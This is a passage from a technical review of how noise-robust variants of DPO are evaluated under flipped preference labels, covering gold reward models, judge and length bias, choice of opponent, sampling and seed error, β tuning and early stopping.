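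Some results count against this explanation. In PLC-DPO's ablations, rescaling the margins alone gains only 1.2 points over DPO, so scale doesn't fully explain the effect. PLC-DPO also has no lead on clean Nectar or ORPO-mix, where faster movement should help too unless DPO had already plateaued. In Wu and colleagues' HH experiment, Dr. DPO beat DPO while staying slightly closer to the reference model. One could test the explanation directly by training DPO until it has moved as far from the reference model as PLC-DPO, then comparing their win rates.

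**They may produce answers that this judge is biased towards.** The answers may be longer, for example, and automated judges often rate longer answers higher. A method that amplifies the model's existing preferences could also amplify a preference for length, which would raise the win rate without improving accuracy. The choice of judge does seem to matter. For the 7B model without flips, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna is 77% with the Skywork judge and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. PLC-DPO still wins with the second judge, so the Skywork judge's bias can explain only part of its lead. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of the remaining lead is due to length.

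Noise-robust methods may be correcting UltraFeedback's own errors. Clean-label DPO trains on any labeling errors in the original dataset, so a method that corrects some of them could legitimately outperform it. Cho and colleagues provide some evidence for this. On 8,000 held-out pairs, 22.9% of the dataset's labels differ from a separate reward model's rankings, and PLC-DPO's flip weight predicts which labels differ with an AUROC of 0.779.

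However, that reward model belongs to the same Skywork family as the judge. The disagreements may be errors in UltraFeedback or differences between Skywork's preferences and those of the model that scored the dataset. Either way, reversing those labels should raise a win rate judged by Skywork. The accuracy results are some evidence against the explanation that training corrected real errors. A model that agreed perfectly with the reward model would match 77% of the dataset's labels, so moving towards such agreement should have raised accuracy above DPO's 66.7%, but accuracy fell.

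Faster movement has the most support of the three explanations because it also accounts for the difference between one and two epochs. If it is correct, quick training improves scores on this benchmark at least as much as resistance to wrong labels does. The ranking could then change if each method were trained to its own best stopping point.

### DPO-PRO and labels that are mostly wrong

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO-PRO, which uses soft labels. Instead of recording only which response won, the dataset gives a probability $q$ that the first response is better, for example from a reward model or several annotators. DPO-PRO assumes that this probability may be somewhat wrong and prepares for the worst case, which is always an error against whatever the model currently prefers. If $m$ is the margin of the first response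 over the second, the loss on a pair is

$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{r\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$$

where $r$ sets how large an error to allow for. (A cap keeps the worst-case probability between 0 and 1.) The last term is a penalty on large margins, and it is strongest when $q$ is close to one half. With ordinary labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. For such data, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first.

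The penalty makes DPO-PRO ignore weak preferences completely. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that the best margin is exactly zero whenever

$$\left|q - \tfrac12\right| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{r}{1+r}}$$

At $r = 0.1$, this covers every soft label between 0.35 and 0.65. At $r = 0.008$, the smallest value in the experiment, it covers those between 0.46 and 0.54.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback for one epoch with β at 0.25, 25 times the value in the PLC-DPO benchmark. A reward model, Eurus-7B, supplied the true preference probabilities $q^*$. They then added noise by replacing each $q^*$ with $(1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*)$, the same formula as for random flips, so their noise level α is the flip rate ε. They call a flip rate of 30%, the highest in the PLC-DPO benchmark, low noise and 60% high noise.

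At a 60% flip rate, the labels are wrong more often than right. A pair on which the better response should win 88% of the time gets a soft label of 0.42, so a method that fit these labels perfectly would prefer the worse response. The table shows the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beats the dataset's chosen response, judged by Eurus-7B and by GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Eurus-7B: no flips | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o mini: no flips | 30% | 60% |
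|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

At a flip rate of 30%, every version of DPO-PRO does worse than DPO and Dr. DPO with both judges. It beats them only at 60%, and without flips under Eurus-7B when $r$ is small. The first paper states that DPO-PRO leads on the reward-model scores at every noise level, but its table shows DPO-PRO behind at 30%. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) report the same runs in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* and acknowledge that DPO-PRO is slightly behind at 30%.

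DPO-PRO's lead at a 60% flip rate comes from learning less. All soft labels at that rate lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so with $r$ at 0.1 the best margin is zero on every pair, and the ideal DPO-PRO model is the reference model. Not learning from misleading labels is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that DPO-PRO can recover the true preferences from them. At 30%, where the labels still contain useful information, DPO-PRO loses a few points because it learns less from them. It also uses the altered probabilities rather than individual flipped labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would memorize wrong labels.

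Both papers include a second task, based on a maternal health programme in India run by the non-profit ARMMAN. Health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week, so a language model writes a short formula that determines which mothers get priority. The two papers' results are hard to reconcile. In the first paper, which uses Llama 3 8B, flipping 30% of the preferences raises DPO-PRO's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9% with $r$ at 0.1. In the second paper, with Phi-3-mini and the same $r$, the win rate falls from 17.7% to 14.4%.

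The second paper also scores the formulas against human-written ones, and on this measure DPO itself does better with 30% flips than without. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise can act as a regularizer by keeping the model from fitting accidental patterns in the preferences. They add that the task's original labels, which came from a language model, were already very noisy. In the UltraFeedback rerun by Luo and colleagues, however, DPO's win rate fell with every increase in the flip rate.

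## What gold reward models and win rates can show

A flip test needs a way to tell which labels are wrong and a way to measure how good the trained model is. A gold reward model provides both, because it labels the training pairs and later scores the model's answers. The experimenters therefore know the exact flip rate and measure the damage by the same preferences they corrupted. Most tests of robust DPO variants instead train on a dataset's own labels and evaluate with a separate judge. Their win rates also depend on how closely the judge agrees with the labels, on the opponent and on chance, and each of these can change a score by more than the gap between many of the methods.

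### Reward models in place of people

The design comes from research on overoptimization. A reward model fitted to human preferences is imperfect, so a language model optimized too far against it gets worse by human standards. Finding the turning point takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized language models against the smaller models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

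Those labels contained no errors. A year later, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced random flips in *AlpacaFarm*. They simulated a pool of 13 annotators by prompting several language models in different ways, then reversed 25% of the labels. They found that this variability was needed to reproduce the pattern seen with human labels, in which win rates peaked and then declined as optimization went on. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, they saw no decline. However, the flips made the simulated annotators somewhat less consistent than people. A single label disagreed with the majority of three others 43% of the time in the simulated pool and 35% of the time among humans.

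Dubois and colleagues scored models with the same pool, without the flips, because random errors in a judge don't change how models rank. A judge that errs at random with probability $e$ turns a win rate $w$ into $e + (1-2e)\,w$. At 25% errors, a true win rate of 60% would become 55%, so its lead over 50% would halve. But systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, can change the ranking.

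*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) added 25% wrong labels to the original gold-reward design. It compared a single reward model with an ensemble of five, using each to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% without wrong labels and about 75% with them. Taking the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimization in both cases, but averaging them prevented it only when the labels were correct, a difference that a test without flipped labels would not have shown.

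DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overoptimize too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 win rates against the dataset's answers as a stand-in for the gold score. The win rates fit the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

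where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A given win rate can therefore belong to a model that has not moved far enough or to one that has moved too far, which is a reason to compare methods at equal distance from the reference model.

A simulated standard represents people better for some questions than for others. Across the systems that Dubois and colleagues tested, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But the human win rates of these systems ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%, while robust DPO variants often differ by only a few points, so the simulation may rank those variants less reliably. The simulated and human results also agreed less on the size of absolute gains. The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003 for a fine-tuned model and for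 versions trained further with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

| Preference training | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| PPO, simulated pool with 25% flips | 46.8 | 43 |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt, no flips | – | 50 |
| PPO, human labels | – | 55.1 |

Training on the simulated pool gained 10 points according to judges from that pool, but nothing according to people. The 7-point advantage of the GPT-4 labels is rare evidence that noisier labels produce a model that people like less. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because the two sets of labels also came from different annotators.

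### Turning scores into labels

A gold reward model scores each response, and experimenters can turn two scores into a label in two ways. They can always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen, or they can draw the label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which often marks the lower-scoring response as chosen when the scores are close. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried sampled labels, got noisier results and settled on always choosing the higher-scoring response. They noted the drawback that these labels carry no information about the gold model's confidence.

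The choice between sampled and higher-score labels makes a large difference to the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, labelled 300,000 pairs both ways with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and the two labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs. About a third of the sampled labels are therefore wrong by the gold ranking, even though none were flipped and DPO's assumptions hold exactly. Randomly flipping 20% of the sampled labels would raise that share only to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.336, or about 40%.

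The share also depends on the scale of the gold scores, because doubling every score makes sampled labels more predictable. A reported noise rate therefore means little unless the experimenters state how they made the labels.

The best margin for DPO depends on which of the two kinds of label is used. If the higher-scoring response always wins, the label is certain even when the two responses are nearly equal, so the best margin is infinite. Flipping these labels at rate ε makes the best margin finite and the same for every pair, $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The table gives the best margins, assuming unlimited data and a model that can set each margin freely.

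| Difference in gold reward | Higher score wins, no flips | Higher score wins, 20% flips | Sampled labels, no flips | Sampled labels, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | infinite | 1.39 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | infinite | 1.39 | 4 | 1.32 |

When labels are sampled, flips shrink margins that were correct. But if labels always favor the higher-scoring reply, the target margin is infinite and flips make it moderate, which could even help by discouraging extreme margins. A correction such as rDPO makes the target infinite again. UltraFeedback's labels also come from comparing scores, so flip tests on it may behave more like the higher-score columns. HH is probably closer to the sampled columns because its annotators chose between two replies.

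### How fast the win rate falls

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) provides the most complete measurement of plain DPO under a gold reward model. Gao, Alon and Metzler used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering the helpfulness prompts in Anthropic's data. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the human preferences to serve as the gold reward model, and fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model to generate text.

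The smaller model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four random pairs. The gold model determined the correct label of each pair. The researchers then added one of three kinds of noise:

- **Random noise** flips every label with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** samples the label by Bradley–Terry after dividing the difference in reward by a constant γ. A larger γ produces more errors, mostly on close pairs.
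- **Gaussian noise** adds a normally distributed error to each response's score and prefers the higher result, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They adjusted each kind of noise to produce wrong labels at rates from 5% to 50%, in steps of 5 points. (Their settings imply that γ = 1, the gold model's own scale, would produce about 21% wrong labels on TL;DR and 29% on the Anthropic data.) They then ran DPO with β = 0.5 and used the gold model to compare the result with the fine-tuned model they had started from. They repeated each experiment with 5 to 10 seeds.

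The win rate fell faster at higher noise levels. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with win rates above 50% on both tasks. At 50%, where the labels are random, training made the model worse.

Part of this pattern follows from how much information the flips destroy. By the bound for rDPO in the theory section, $n$ pairs with random flips are worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ pairs with correct labels. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest gold score a reward model can deliver grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Combining the two results for 300,000 pairs gives a rough prediction:

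| Flip rate | Equivalent correct pairs | Square root of the logarithm | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300,000 | 3.55 | – |
| 10% | 192,000 | 3.49 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 108,000 | 3.40 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 48,000 | 3.28 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 12,000 | 3.06 | 0.22 |
| 45% | 3,000 | 2.83 | 0.24 |

The first 10 percentage points of flips reduced performance only slightly because the dataset had more pairs than it needed. Going from 40% to 45% reduced performance more than going from 30% to 40%. This calculation combines two different settings, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful. It suggests that the steep decline would begin at a lower flip rate in a smaller dataset.

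The choice of opponent also flattens the win-rate curve at low noise rates. When a model already beats its starting point on nearly every prompt, a drop in reward has less effect on its win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fall from 95% to 90% corresponds to a drop in reward of 0.75, while a fall from 55% to 50% corresponds to only 0.20. The harm from low noise rates may therefore be larger than it appears from the win rates.

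Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at equal noise rates. This is surprising, since random flips also affect pairs with a large gap in quality, where a wrong label should do more damage. Both tasks used labeled pairs of responses sampled from one small model, so few pairs may have had a large gap.

They also tested possible remedies. Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse, and a higher dropout rate (randomly disabling more of the network during training) made them significantly worse. Removing pairs with a small gap in gold reward worked better. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, keeping only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80% confident improved every result, although it discarded more than half the data. Filtering didn't help with random noise, because random flips are as common among clear pairs as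 among close ones. The filter used the gold model's scores, which a practitioner wouldn't have.

### When the judge and the labels disagree

The flip tests on UltraFeedback use a Skywork judge, and a reward model from the same family disagrees with 22.9% of the dataset's labels. Random flips at rate ε raise this disagreement to ε + (1 − 2ε) × 0.229:

| Injected flips | Labels that contradict the Skywork model |
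|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 28.3% |
| 20% | 33.7% |
| 30% | 39.2% |

By the judge's standard, 23% of the labels in the "clean" condition are already wrong, and flipping 30% of the labels adds only 16 percentage points. A gold-reward test with the same flip rates would start at zero. The Skywork disagreements are also unlikely to be random. If the judge's scoring favors different qualities from the scoring used to label the dataset, DPO can learn the dataset's preferences perfectly and score lower as a result.

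The size of a win rate also depends on the judge. In Kim and colleagues' test of DPO-PRO, DPO's win rate with no flipped labels was 14 points lower when judged by Eurus-7B, which had also supplied the preferences, than when judged by GPT-4o mini.

Changing the judge can also shrink the differences between methods. Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare answers from their 7B models, trained on unflipped labels, with answers from DPO. The comparison covered all 80 Vicuna prompts and 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

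| Method | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 51.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| ROPO | 71.9 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 76.9 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 56.8 |

The methods are in the same order in every column, which supports the ranking. But ROPO's lead over DPO on Vicuna falls from 22 points to 5. With Claude as the judge, PLC-DPO and ROPO score almost the same on AlpacaEval 2.

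A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning answers are, because a barely better answer counts as a full win. Claude separately rated each answer from 1 to 10. On Vicuna, where PLC-DPO won 61% of comparisons, its average rating was 6.9 and DPO's was 6.6. Mean gold scores would show the size of the difference directly.

Length is the best-documented bias. Dubois and colleagues found that both their crowdworkers and their simulated annotators preferred longer answers. The average answer grew from 278 characters before preference training to 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16, and PPO lengthened answers further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, rely more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training loss changed the win rate at a given distance from the reference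 model but did not stop overoptimization.

Answer length could distort a flip test in particular. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, DPO trains the model to write longer answers, and random flips weaken this preference along with all the others. A judge that favours length would then score the shorter answers lower, which would exaggerate the harm from the flips. A method that restored the length would look robust even if it recovered no other preference. Mean answer lengths at each flip rate would help to detect this.

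### What the opponent changes

What a win rate shows depends on the opponent. A win rate against the model before preference training, often called the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), shows whether training on the flipped labels helped. A win rate against a model trained with DPO on the same flipped labels shows whether the robust method works better than DPO on that data. A win rate against a model trained with DPO on clean labels shows how much of the damage from the flipped labels remains.

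rDPO's result in the UltraFeedback experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how the verdict can change. After two epochs with 30% flips, rDPO won 40.0% against clean-label DPO, and DPO on the same flipped labels won 34.5%. If the scores follow Bradley–Terry, rDPO would beat that weaker DPO model about 56% of the time. An estimate for the SFT opponent is also possible, because Cho and colleagues found that DPO on clean labels beat it on 78.4% of the UltraFeedback prompts. Their training run was different, so this estimate is rougher.

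| Opponent | Win rate of rDPO at 30% flips | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | about 71% (estimated) | Training on the flipped labels helped |
| DPO on the same flipped labels | about 56% (estimated) | rDPO was a better choice than DPO |
| DPO on clean labels | 40.0% (measured) | rDPO did not undo the damage |

All three conclusions can be true at once, so a paper that reports only one can make rDPO look like a success or a failure, depending on which one it reports.

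An opponent trained on the flipped labels also gets worse as the flip rate rises, which can raise a method's win rate even if the method hasn't improved. In the Nectar test, for example, ROPO's win rate rose from 25.9% to 69.3% as the flip rate increased. Unless the flips made ROPO itself better, it would still win at most about 26% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels.

The SFT model is too easy to beat. For the 1.5B model, it won only 5% of comparisons with DPO on the Vicuna prompts, so most methods would score close to 100% against it and their differences would be hard to see. Other tests use fixed text as the opponent, such as the dataset's chosen responses. This text is the same at every flip rate and doesn't depend on how a training run turned out. Preference accuracy needs no opponent, but in the RW-DPO experiment it ranked the methods almost in reverse.

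### Chance and a lucky opponent

With $n$ independent prompts and a true win rate $w$, the standard error of the measured win rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

Ties make it slightly smaller. Near 50%, this gives:

| Prompts | Example | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Vicuna | 5.6 points | ±11 points |
| 200 | Claude's AlpacaEval 2 sample | 3.5 points | ±7 points |
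| 805 | AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | UltraFeedback test prompts | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

The difference between two methods is less certain than either score. If the errors were independent, its standard error would be 7.9 points with 80 prompts and 1.6 with 2,000. Methods that answer the same prompts against the same opponent usually share some error, so the true standard error is somewhat lower. Even so, a difference of a few points on Vicuna is weak evidence that one method is better.

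These errors reflect only the choice of prompts. Retraining a model with another seed also changes its answers, and testing on more prompts can't remove that variation. Cho and colleagues measured it by training three methods on unflipped UltraFeedback labels with seeds 42, 43 and 44. The opponent was always the DPO model trained with seed 42. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each method's three win rates.

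| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

DPO should have a win rate of 50% against itself, but its three seeds average 41.3% on Vicuna. The opponent was the DPO model with seed 42, and the average includes that model's comparison with itself, presumably a 50% tie. If so, the other two models averaged only 37% on Vicuna, 45% on the UltraFeedback prompts and 46% on AlpacaEval 2. The shortfall on UltraFeedback is about four times the sampling error for 2,000 prompts, so the opponent was probably a better model than the other two, although they differed only in seed.

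A lucky opponent lowers every score in a table. Against this one, a method exactly as good as a typical DPO run would score about 37% on Vicuna and appear much worse than DPO. If the Vicuna flip test used the same opponent, as seems likely, then γ-PO and Dr. DPO with 20% flips would be at least as good as a typical DPO model trained on clean labels, even though they scored only 43.8% and 43.1%. PLC-DPO's score of 66.3% would rise to about 77% against an average DPO rerun, if the scores follow Bradley–Terry.

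The lucky run distorts the comparison with 50%, which is the basis for claims to match or beat clean-label DPO. It affects the ranking of the methods less, since they were all compared with the same DPO run. Running the tested methods with more seeds would not correct the distortion, because they would still be compared with that run. Experimenters need several DPO opponents, or at least a row in the table for DPO retrained with other seeds.

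DPO without flips scores exactly 50.0% in Luo and colleagues' two-epoch results, so they appear to have used a separate opponent for each of their three seeds, which averages out some of the luck. If DPO runs vary by about 3 points on the UltraFeedback prompts, as they did for Cho and colleagues, an average over three still has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO lead clean-label DPO by 3 to 5 points, about two to three times that uncertainty. These leads recur at every flip rate, but Luo and colleagues probably used the same three opponents each time, so the repeated leads are not independent confirmations.

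## Whether the gains survive tuned temperature and early stopping

The flip tests on UltraFeedback used a single β, learning rate and training length for plain DPO, so a better-tuned DPO might close some of the gap to PLC-DPO and RW-DPO. The evidence on HH is more direct. Dr. DPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO at every β tested, with and without flips. In one experiment with 40% flips, stopping early recovered nearly half of the performance DPO had lost. None of these studies tuned β, learning rate and stopping point equally thoroughly for every method.

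### What each study tuned

The table shows which settings the methods shared and which ones the researchers varied.

| Study | Same for every method | Varied for the proposed method | Varied for DPO | Flip rate or clean labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews and HH | 1,000 steps, batches of 16 (film reviews) | assumed flip rate, four values (HH) | stopping point, five checkpoints (film reviews) | rDPO's loss assumes a known flip rate |
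| Wu and colleagues, HH | β 0.1, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, one epoch | β′ left at 1; separate sweeps of β and β′ | separate sweep of β | none for Dr. DPO |
| Cho and colleagues, UltraFeedback | β 0.01, learning rate 10⁻⁵, one epoch | one of three presets | nothing | none for PLC-DPO |
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | β 0.01, learning rate 10⁻⁵, two epochs, last checkpoint | suspicion threshold, three values | nothing | true flip rate for cDPO and rDPO |
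| Luo and colleagues, simulation | small penalty on large parameters | 18 combinations of two constants | nothing | correct validation labels for every tuned method |

Some other methods also had extra help in their tests. PerpCorrect had about 50 verified pairs, and Kim and colleagues reported DPO-PRO at three values of its constant. β also varies widely across the studies, from 0.01 in the UltraFeedback tests to 0.5 in the gold-reward experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler.

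Sharing one recipe gives each method equal compute, but it can favour one method. A learning rate that is too low for DPO may be adequate for a method that moves faster. Cho and colleagues also had some freedom in choosing PLC-DPO's preset. They compared the conservative, balanced and aggressive presets on the evaluation prompts, and cite this comparison as their reason for using the aggressive one throughout.

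The choice of constants probably didn't create PLC-DPO's lead. Cho and colleagues retrained the 7B model on unflipped UltraFeedback labels with 24 settings, changing one constant at a time. Its average win rate against DPO over three prompt sets ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%, and the default scored 58.3%. Every setting beat DPO, but DPO was always run with the same setting, and nobody did a similar sweep for it. The 11.5-point range shows how much ordinary tuning can matter on this benchmark.

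The simulation by Luo and colleagues shows directly how a larger search can change a ranking. They report RW-DPO's relative error, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, for searches of different sizes:

| Method | Settings tried | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| RW-DPO, threshold fixed at 1.25 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.580 |
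| RW-DPO, threshold fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.479 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO, threshold fixed at 0.85 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.644 |
| RW-DPO, best of three thresholds | 3 | 0.420 | 0.534 |
| RW-DPO, best of six thresholds | 6 | 0.393 | 0.531 |
| RW-DPO, full search | 18 | 0.381 | 0.526 |

The other robust methods had 3 to 7 settings each. Under random flips, the exact likelihood reached 0.385, PLC-DPO 0.394 and rDPO 0.406. RW-DPO would trail all three if it had only three thresholds to choose from, and would still trail the exact likelihood with six. It comes first only with the full search. Its rank among the robust methods therefore depends on the search, but its large improvement over DPO does not, since a fixed threshold already gives one.

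A larger search also gains more from luck. Reruns of one DPO setting varied with a standard deviation of 3 points on the UltraFeedback prompts. With that much variation, the best of 5 equally good settings will score about 3.5 points above average, and the best of 18 about 5.5 points above. Researchers can remove this advantage by retraining the winning setting with new seeds and scoring it on new prompts.

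### Changing β under flips

Wu and colleagues report several sweeps of β, but they show the results as curves and give few numbers. They start with the film-review task, where adding 10% or 30% flips at β = 0.1 makes DPO move away from the reference model and gain reward more slowly over one epoch. At 40% flips, lowering β still leaves DPO well short of its result on unflipped labels.

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that β can't protect DPO against flips. But we shouldn't expect any method to recover everything when 40% of labels are randomly flipped, because by the error bound for rDPO, such a dataset is only as informative as a correctly labelled one 4% of its size. The more useful comparison is between DPO and a robust method, each at its own best β.

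They provide a version of this comparison for Dr. DPO. On film reviews, with no flips and with 40% flips, they report that Dr. DPO earns more reward than DPO and is more stable as β changes. On HH, Dr. DPO has higher preference accuracy than DPO at every β and flip rate they test. Tuning β within that range therefore can't reverse the HH ranking, because Dr. DPO is more accurate even at DPO's best β, and choosing its own best β can't lower its accuracy.

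The HH sweep is the strongest evidence that a robust method's gain survives a tuned temperature. However, it measures accuracy, not the quality of the model's answers, and it varies only β, with the learning rate and training length held fixed.

Holding those two settings fixed could matter because β has little effect on the speed of early training under some optimizers. The DPO gradient is proportional to β, but AdamW largely cancels a factor that all gradients share. However, β still determines how far the model must move before the gradient from a pair fades, which is ten times as far at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1.

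A short run at β = 0.01 may therefore end long before most pairs reach the point where β limits them. In that case, lowering β further would change little, and DPO would benefit more from a higher learning rate or more steps. This plausibly describes the UltraFeedback tests, where DPO still improved a great deal in its second epoch. In a longer run, or one with β at 0.1 or above, β affects the final model more.

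The best β depends on the quality of the reference model as well as on label flips. Wu and colleagues made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on worse responses, but left the preference pairs unchanged. The best β for DPO fell as the share of bad responses rose, on both film reviews and HH. When all the fine-tuning responses were of low quality, β = 0.01 gave better film reviews than β = 0.1. A lower β lets the trained model move further from the reference model, which helps when the reference model is poor. Two flip studies with different reference models may therefore need different values of β even if their flip rates are the same.

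Raising β didn't generally help in the gold-reward experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler, but they had started from 0.5, which is already high.

### Equal tuning without flips

A small experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how misleading a shared β can be. They replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in DPO's derivation with four other measures of distance between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and three α-divergences. They trained each variant on HH without injected flips, first at β = 0.1 and then at a β chosen for that variant.

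| Divergence | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at chosen β | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (plain DPO) | 54.36 | 55.40 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.36 | 54.75 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.3 | 45.02 | 54.59 | 0.0001 |
| α = 0.5 | 44.06 | 56.60 | 0.000001 |
| α = 0.7 | 41.17 | 58.45 | 0.000001 |

At the shared β, the variants differ by 13.2 points, and the last variant looks like a clear failure. After tuning, the range narrows to 3.9 points and that variant scores highest. β means something different in each loss, so using the same value for all of them was not an equal test.

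In the same table, tuning DPO's β removed nearly half of Dr. DPO's small lead on unflipped labels. Dr. DPO scored 56.67% at β = 0.1, which is 2.3 points above DPO at the same β and 1.3 points above DPO at its chosen β. Dr. DPO might also have improved with a different β, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between two tuned methods.

Tuning β raised plain DPO's win rate by only 1.0 point, much less than it did for the α-divergences. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO leads DPO by 12.7 points. Tuning β alone could close that gap only if β mattered far more with flips than without them. This is possible, because flips change the best margins, but the curves Wu and colleagues report show no sign of such a large effect.

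### Stopping early

The film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues directly tests early stopping under injected flips, since it reports mean reward at five points during training. All runs in this table used 40% flipped labels.

| Steps | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
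| 800 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Stopping DPO at step 200 instead of step 1,000 would raise its reward from 0.88 to 0.93. This 0.05 gain is nearly half of the 0.11 difference between DPO's final score and rDPO's. SLiC would gain 0.04 and IPO 0.03, while cDPO would gain almost nothing. The best DPO checkpoint might be even earlier, but there are no measurements before step 200.

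DPO's worst result came at step 400, before the model had gone through the data once. With batches of 16, it had seen 6,400 of its 10,000 training pairs. Repeated training on the same wrong labels therefore can't have caused the drop, although pairs can share a review because the researchers made six pairs from every four reviews. The reward recovered to 0.88 by step 600. A temporary drop like this looks more like unstable training than steady memorization, and a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

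rDPO didn't need early stopping in this experiment. It had already reached 0.99 by step 200, close to the highest reward the classifier can give, and stayed there. The task is easy enough that a strong push towards positive reviews is nearly all the model needs to learn. This makes it a favourable case for rDPO, whose push on each pair is larger than DPO's.

Wu and colleagues also tracked preference accuracy during training on HH at different flip rates. Dr. DPO improved faster and was ahead of DPO early in training. Its advantage therefore can't come entirely from DPO getting worse late in the run, although faster learning could explain part of it.

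Cho and colleagues evaluated checkpoints from training on the original HH labels, without added flips. They found that every method eventually produced a model worse than the one it started from. They explain that the replies in HH, which older models wrote, are worse than what the starting model could already produce. PLC-DPO declined later than the other methods. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the others.

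If these win rates follow Bradley–Terry and share an opponent, PLC-DPO would have beaten the best other method about 72% of the time at that point. Cho and colleagues also compared each method's best checkpoint with the starting model, which avoids the unfairness that a fixed stopping point could create for methods that peak earlier. Only PLC-DPO earned more reward than the starting model, so by this measure the best point to stop the other methods was before any preference training.

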